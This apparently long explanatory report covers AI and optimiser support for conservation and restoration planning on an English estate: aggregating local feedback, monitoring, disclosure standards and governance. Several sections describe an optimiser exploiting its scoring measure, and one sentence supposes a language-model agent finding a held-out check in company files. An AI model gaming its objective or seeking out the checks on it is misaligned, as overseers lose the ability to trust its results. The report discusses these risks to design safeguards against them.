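Strict limits are less suitable for qualities that vary gradually. In *Navigating Spatial Trade-offs in Restoration Planning*, Moreno-Faguett, Castillo-Mandujano and colleagues argue that excluding all land with a high risk of fire, human disturbance or invasive species could rule out places of great ecological value. They instead made the chance of lasting success one of four objectives in a restoration plan for Chile. Their plan replaced 16.6% of the land selected by a plan that ignored this chance. It scored 11.1 percentage points higher on that objective and lost less than 5% on each of the other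 three. The land company could use a strict limit to protect an ancient fen and a target to reduce disturbance along a footpath.

### Feedback from people who disagree

People other than the trustees also have a stake in the estate. In *Reconciling top-down and bottom-up conservation priorities with reinforcement learning from human feedback*, Silvestro, Goria and colleagues propose a way for local people to influence CAPTAIN's plans. The planner produces a plan from data on species, threats and costs. Local people respond to it and the planner revises it, repeatedly, until the result is acceptable.

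In the proposed formula, the total reward is the planner's usual reward plus *α* times a reward based on people's feedback. A higher *α* gives local preferences more influence relative to biological targets. People can give feedback by choosing between two plans, and a statistical model then estimates how much they value each. They can also mark places on a map, such as a sacred site, which the program turns into areas of penalty or reward, or write comments, which a language model converts into numbers.

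The difficulty is combining feedback from groups that want different things. Suppose three groups rate the estate's plans from 0 to 10:

| | Residents | Farmers | Birdwatchers | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 9 | 9 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Plan B | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5.3 | 5 |
| Plan C | 4 | 4 | 9 | 5.7 | 4 |

Plan A scores best on average, but the birdwatchers find it unacceptable. Giving them more weight could change the result, but someone would have to decide how much more. The proposal is instead to choose the plan with the best result for the worst-served group, which here is plan B.

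The rule comes from research on language models. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) proved that training on a single combined reward must fall short for a group with distinctive preferences, and the minimum shortfall they derived is larger for smaller groups. In one of their tests, most people wanted positive film reviews and a minority wanted short ones. The model trained on a single reward wrote positive reviews but did not keep them short.

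Favouring the worst-served group applies the worst-case rule to groups instead of readings, and it has similar weaknesses. A group can gain by exaggerating. If the birdwatchers rate plan B at 1 instead of 5, the rule switches to plan C, their favourite. The ratings also have to be comparable across groups, but one group's 5 may mean "quite good" and another's "barely tolerable".

Choosing the plan that is best for the worst-served group, as Silvestro and colleagues propose, can produce a compromise that satisfies nobody, which is their own objection to averaging. Suppose two groups rate a northern footpath 10 and 0, a southern one 0 and 10, and a middle route 4 and 4. Averaging rejects the middle route, but their rule chooses it because its lowest rating is 4 rather than 0. The rule's advantage is that a majority can't outvote a small group simply by being larger. The proposal also lets the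 planner return several acceptable plans for people to discuss, which is probably safer than letting any formula settle the conflict.

This is still a proposal, with no field results or tests with actual communities yet. Silvestro and colleagues first posted it in November 2025 and revised it in August 2026. The first version, *Reconciling top-down conservation priorities with bottom-up local needs*, had no rule for handling conflicts between groups. The team plans to test the software on language models playing local people, but accepts that these can't replace real consultation.

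A company that tries the method should keep its limits on irreversible harm outside the formula, because a high enough *α* would otherwise let popular feedback outweigh the survival of a species.

### When the AI should decide, offer options or ask

*Power and accountability in reinforcement learning applications to environmental policy (2022)* notes that reinforcement learning closely resembles adaptive management, in which people act, observe the results and adjust. That makes it a reasonable tool for such problems. But the study also raises concerns about the opacity of the resulting decisions, so the company should settle in advance which ones the AI may make alone.

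The AI can make a choice itself if the choice is within limits that people have set, a mistake would be easy to reverse, and the same option is best under every credible interpretation of the measure. Choosing which of two similar fields to mow first would usually meet these conditions.

The AI should offer options when the ranking depends on what people value or on weights they haven't agreed on. For the estate, it would present plans A, B and C in their original units and explain that the preferred plan changes at weights of about 14% and 54%. A few clearly different plans are more useful than 50 similar ones. *Decision support for sustainable forest harvest planning using multi-scenario multiobjective robust optimization (2024)* treats reducing the mental effort of such comparisons as one of the software's functions.

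The AI should ask a question when the answer could change the plan and is worth more than the delay. An ecologist can answer "Do lapwings nest on the wet pasture?", but only the trustees can answer "Would you give up £2 million to keep four more pairs?" The AI should also ask before any irreversible loss and when it finds a habitat that the measures don't cover. If no plan satisfies all the limits, it should ask, and never relax a limit on its own.

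The company must also decide what happens while the AI waits for a reply. Troupin and Carmel recommend starting with the places that are included in every plan. All three of the estate's plans put houses along the road, so the company can start building there while the trustees decide about the meadow and the wet pasture.

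## Checking the system in use and reporting its doubts

Once work starts on the estate, the land company can begin to find out whether its measure was right, but it will learn little unless it has decided beforehand what to compare with what.

### Before launch

The company should first choose one version of the measure, and of the map and survey records behind it, and keep using it. The UK government has a legal target to halt the decline in species abundance in England by 2030, and Defra's *Indicators of species abundance in England* (2025) explains that the law requires every year's index to be calculated by the same method. If the official habitat score changes during the project, the company can score the plan under both the old and new versions.

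Next, the company should run the optimiser on the measure alone, without profit, limits or corrections. Manheim recommends "pre-gaming", in which designers imagine how people could exploit a measure before adopting it, but warns that people often do this badly. An optimiser makes this easier because it finds the exploits itself. If the highest-scoring plan clears every patch of scrub and creates the same meadow in every field, an ecologist can see what the score rewards. The company should keep that plan to compare with later ones, because a later plan that resembles it may be exploiting the measure in the same way.

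The last step before launch is to choose the held-out measure and survey it, because nobody can count a field's original birds once digging has started. A habitat score needs a check such as a bird count, rather than a second score from the same map. The people who tune the optimiser shouldn't see the results for each site. If they adjust the objective after every survey until the bird counts look right, they are optimising for birds too and will need a new check.

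The check should use raw counts. Defra smooths the record for each species before combining the records, partly because its method was better at predicting data the team had set aside when the data were smoothed. Defra now accepts that smoothed data are simply easier to predict.

### Random sites and matched sites

While the system is in use, the company should survey a random sample of the sites the optimiser chose. If the site manager picks the sample, the best-kept sites may be over-represented.

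A random sample gives a fair average but can miss rare, serious errors. If a flaw in the scoring inflates the scores of 2% of the chosen sites, a sample of 30 has only a 45% chance of including one of them, and raising that to 95% would take about 150 sites. The company should also survey the few sites that contribute most to the total score, and report those results separately.

It also needs to survey similar sites that the optimiser didn't choose. Suppose the chosen fields go from 10 bird species to 13 in five years, while the others go from 10 to 12. The work probably added about one species, and mild winters may explain the other two.

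Each pair of fields should match in habitat, soil, past management and first score. The first score matters because a field that a surveyor scored too low will seem to improve at the next survey. A comparison field with an equally low first score is more likely to have the same kind of error, so the false gain tends to cancel out.

Repeated rough surveys beat a single perfect one in CAPTAIN's simulations, so the company should spread its survey budget over several years.

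### How many sites to survey

Suppose the optimiser improves fields from 8 to 16 units per hectare. The earlier survey of 22 fields found 0.4 more bird species for each extra unit, which gives a forecast gain of 3.2 species. The company wants to know whether the true gain is smaller. The number of matched pairs it needs is roughly

*n* = 7.85 × (*s*/*g*)² + 2

where *g* is the gap between the forecast and the true gain, and *s* is the standard deviation of the difference in gain between the two fields in a pair. The 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% threshold. The extra 2 is there because the company has to estimate *s* from the same data. If *s* is 4 species:

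| True gain | Gap from the forecast | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 species | 15 |
| Half the forecast | 1.6 | 52 |
| Three-quarters of the forecast | 0.8 | 199 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed. Poor matching also increases it. If *s* is 6 instead of 4, the middle row rises to 113 pairs.

A single estate can probably afford only the first row. With 15 pairs, it would usually detect if the work had done nothing for birds, but it would detect a score that overstates the gain by a factor of two only about 30% of the time. Neighbouring estates that use the same score could pool their surveys.

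The company should also plan for false alarms. Ten independent annual tests at the 5% threshold have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm, even if the forecast is right. A first alarm could lead to a larger survey, and a second in a row to a pause.

### Signs of trouble

Wildlife data routinely arrive late, so Defra won't be able to assess its 2030 target until 2032. The optimiser's choices are available immediately, and three of the four signs below can be spotted without new fieldwork.

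| Sign | What it suggests | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| The score rises but the held-out measure stays flat | The score doesn't track wildlife, or wildlife needs more time | Survey older sites that had the same work |
| Choices cluster at a category boundary | The optimiser is exploiting the boundary | Move the boundary slightly and run the search again |
| One coefficient decides the plan | The choice depends on a single judgement | Trace the coefficient to its source and try other plausible values |
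| Gains come from reclassification | The records have changed more than the land | Recalculate with the original categories |

Each sign can have an innocent cause. Suppose 20 of a developer's sites are within 0.01 hectares of the 0.2-hectare exemption threshold, and 17 of them are on the exempt side. If the threshold had no influence, the developer would get a split at least that favourable about once in 780 cases. But builders may like plots of that size for other reasons, so the company should check whether the same cluster appears in sites from before August 2026, when the exemption began. If it does, the exemption didn't cause it.

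The company can calculate how much of the gain comes from reclassification. If the score rises by 30 units, but by only 9 under the original categories and condition ratings, the other 21 came from changes in the records. Some of those changes may be corrections, but the company shouldn't count a corrected mistake as new habitat.

A steady average in the held-out measure can also hide declines in some species, so Defra publishes the overall trend together with how many species in its index rose and how many fell. The company can do the same for its birds.

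### Making a measure harder to exploit

Manheim discusses several tactics for measures that people have a reason to exploit, including secrecy, randomisation, diversification and specifying the measure after the fact. All four have drawbacks.

A measure kept secret from people tends not to stay secret, because they work it out from who gets rewarded, and managers whose own performance depends on the results have a reason to leak it. Keeping a held-out measure from an ordinary optimiser is easier and isn't unfair to anyone. But a language-model agent that can open the company's files may find the measure, so the survey results should be kept on a separate system.

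Randomising the weights in a measure makes exploitation less rewarding for people, but they may find it unfair to earn different amounts for the same work. It doesn't change the plan chosen by an optimiser that maximises the average score. If the weight on hedgerows is equally likely to be 1 or 3, the optimiser chooses the same plan as it would with a fixed weight of 2. Choosing the survey sites at random is more useful. If an offset seller can save £5,000 by skimping on maintenance, and there is a 10% chance of a survey that would reveal it, a penalty above £50,000 makes skimping unprofitable on average.

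Diversification means using several measures. Manheim points out that someone has to check each new measure for exploits, and that adding measures doesn't help if the same trick works on all of them. For example, testing pupils in more subjects won't stop them cheating in exams.

Specification after the fact means choosing part of a measure, such as its weights, once the work is done. People can't optimise for weights that haven't been chosen, but they get feedback late, and whoever sets the weights can favour a friend. Manheim suggests explaining the process in advance and letting someone who isn't directly involved choose. A lottery with rules set beforehand would also prevent favouritism.

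A planning authority has less freedom to use these tactics than a company checking its own software. In England it must follow its published plan unless other relevant considerations justify a departure, and it must give reasons for refusing permission. A threshold that is secret, random or set after the application would be hard to reconcile with those duties, and unfair to firms that have to design a scheme without knowing what will pass. Using several published measures would still give firms fair notice, as would random inspections if firms know the rules and penalties in advance.

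The company can use all four tactics in its internal checks, because nobody loses a permission or a payment as a result of them. For example, an outside ecologist could choose an extra group of species to survey after the plan is final. But if the company pays offset sellers by results, the sellers need to know the terms before they sign.

Manheim also suggests using some measures only as warnings. A driver can rarely diagnose a fault from an engine noise, but can tell that something is wrong. Held-out measures work well as warnings. If the site manager's bonus depends on the lapwing count, the count becomes a target and needs its own check.

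### Two reports on the same plan

Suppose the trustees receive this report on plan B, the one that leaves the wet pasture alone:

> The system compared 2 million plans. Plan B earns £8 million, exceeds the statutory biodiversity requirement by 10 units, and is within 0.5% of the best possible solution. The system recommends approving it.

Every sentence could be true. But the 0.5% only describes how close the search came to the highest possible value of its objective, and a trustee could easily take it as confidence that the plan is good for nature. A better report on the same plan would be:

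> Plan B puts houses along the road and on the meadow. It earns £8 million, £2 million less than plan A and £2 million more than plan C. It scores 10 units above the legal minimum for habitat on the version of the statutory biodiversity metric that the trustees approved in March. The metric does not count animals, and ecologists who trapped ground invertebrates in southern England found no reliable link between them and the metric. Separate forecasts suggest that lapwings will fall from ten pairs to seven (range 4 to 9) and that invertebrates will stay at about 60 species (range 50 to 70). The local bird club thinks the lapwing forecast is too high. Plan A has the best habitat score, and plan C is best for threatened species. Plan B comes first if the habitat score has 14% to 54% of the weight and the other two measures share the rest equally. If a spring survey finds most of the lapwings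 nesting on the meadow, the recommendation will change from plan B to plan C. Damage to the meadow would take about 20 years to repair. The trustees need to decide whether four more pairs of lapwings are worth £2 million.

The second report is longer but fits on a page. The doubts it lists are specific enough to affect the decision, whereas a statement such as "all biodiversity measures have limitations" would apply equally to all three plans. It also contains forecasts that later surveys could show to be wrong, such as the range of four to nine pairs of lapwings.

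### What disclosure standards require

Nature disclosure standards don't cover all of this. They apply to a company's whole business rather than a choice between plans, so some of the difference is reasonable.

The European Union's standards go furthest towards covering a company's own effects on nature. *ESRS E4* (2025), a draft by EFRAG, the EU's adviser on company reporting, requires companies to consider a metric's baseline, how often they monitor it and whether readers can see how it relates to the company's impacts. EFRAG regards data collected on site or by remote sensing as the best evidence, but allows estimates. Companies that use offsets must describe the offsets' aim, cost, area, type and quality criteria. The draft does not require companies to say who disputes a metric or whether another metric would reverse the conclusion.

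The European Commission adopted its revised standards in July 2026, so the final wording may differ from EFRAG's draft. The law firm Linklaters (2026) reports that neither the European Parliament nor the Council objected before the September deadline. The standards become compulsory from the 2027 financial year, according to EY's *European Commission adopts revised ESRS for sustainability reporting* (2026). A company that operates only in England will probably not have to follow them.

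The International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), which writes reporting standards for investors, has proposed guidance on nature. The accountancy body ICAEW is collecting its members' views until 18 December (*Two weeks to feedback on ISSB plans to improve nature disclosures*, 2026). Companies using the guidance would have to report what share of their assets or activities is vulnerable to nature-related risks, according to a July staff paper from ISSB, *Overview of the likely effects of the proposed Practice Statement* (2026). They would also have to test their resilience under different scenarios. The guidance is voluntary unless a country makes it compulsory. It covers risks to the company's prospects, so if losing the lapwings wouldn't affect the business, the company might have nothing to report.

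A third effort tries to standardise the measures. Nature Positive Initiative's *Landmark State of Nature Indicators and Metrics launched* announced four core indicators in October 2026. The indicators, drawn from a review of more than 600 metrics, cover the extent of ecosystems, their condition, extinction risk and species populations. The Taskforce on Nature-related Financial Disclosures (TNFD), whose voluntary framework hundreds of companies use, has adopted them. Having four separate figures makes it harder for a company to hide a fall in species behind a gain in habitat.

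The company still has to choose how to calculate each figure. In a review posted shortly before the launch, Sanchez-Ortiz and colleagues found that existing guidance, including the initiative's own framework, didn't match named metrics to particular kinds of business and ecosystem. They also note that STAR, which appears often in such guidance, doesn't directly measure the state of nature. One of TNFD's criteria is that a metric "responds measurably, reliably and predictably to change", but the criterion doesn't define those adverbs.

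### Who may change the measure or stop the system

It should be possible to stop the system quickly, because otherwise the wet pasture may be gone before the dispute is settled. Changing the measure should be a slow process, so that the company can't easily switch measures whenever a result is unwelcome.

Ministers must take independent expert advice before they change the list of species in England's species index. Some people who responded to Defra feared that a new list could make the target easier to meet. This protection may delay useful additions for years, because consultation is expensive and Defra plans none on the list until after the 2030 assessment.

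Small technical choices need the same protection. In 2025 Defra had yet to decide how strongly to smooth the index for the official test, which compares 2029 with 2030. If it decided after seeing the results, it could pick a level of smoothing that met the target.

The risk is greatest when the party that profits also chooses the measure. Suppose a plan has no overall effect on nature, and each of five independent measures is as likely to show a gain as a loss. The chance that at least one shows a gain is 97%, so a company could usually claim an improvement by reporting only a favourable measure, without falsifying anything.

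The EU has addressed a similar conflict of interest among firms that rate companies on environmental and social issues. A&O Shearman's *Delegated Regulations on transparency and integrity of ESG rating activities* (2026) reports new rules on separating a provider's ratings from its other activities. On the estate, the consultant who recommends the measure shouldn't also sell the offsets or earn a fee that depends on approval.

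The trustees can approve the measure and the limits, with advice from an ecologist they appoint. They also have an interest in the estate's profit, so they should publish the ecologist's advice. The company may propose a change to the measure, but the change should apply only to the next search, and the trustees should see how the current plan scores under both versions. Neither the software team nor the AI should be able to edit the measure, the limits or the survey data.

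The ecologist, the site manager or any trustee should be able to pause irreversible work without first proving that something is wrong. The pause could lapse after 30 days unless the trustees extend it, so one person can't block the project indefinitely. During a pause, mowing and grazing should continue under the last approved plan.
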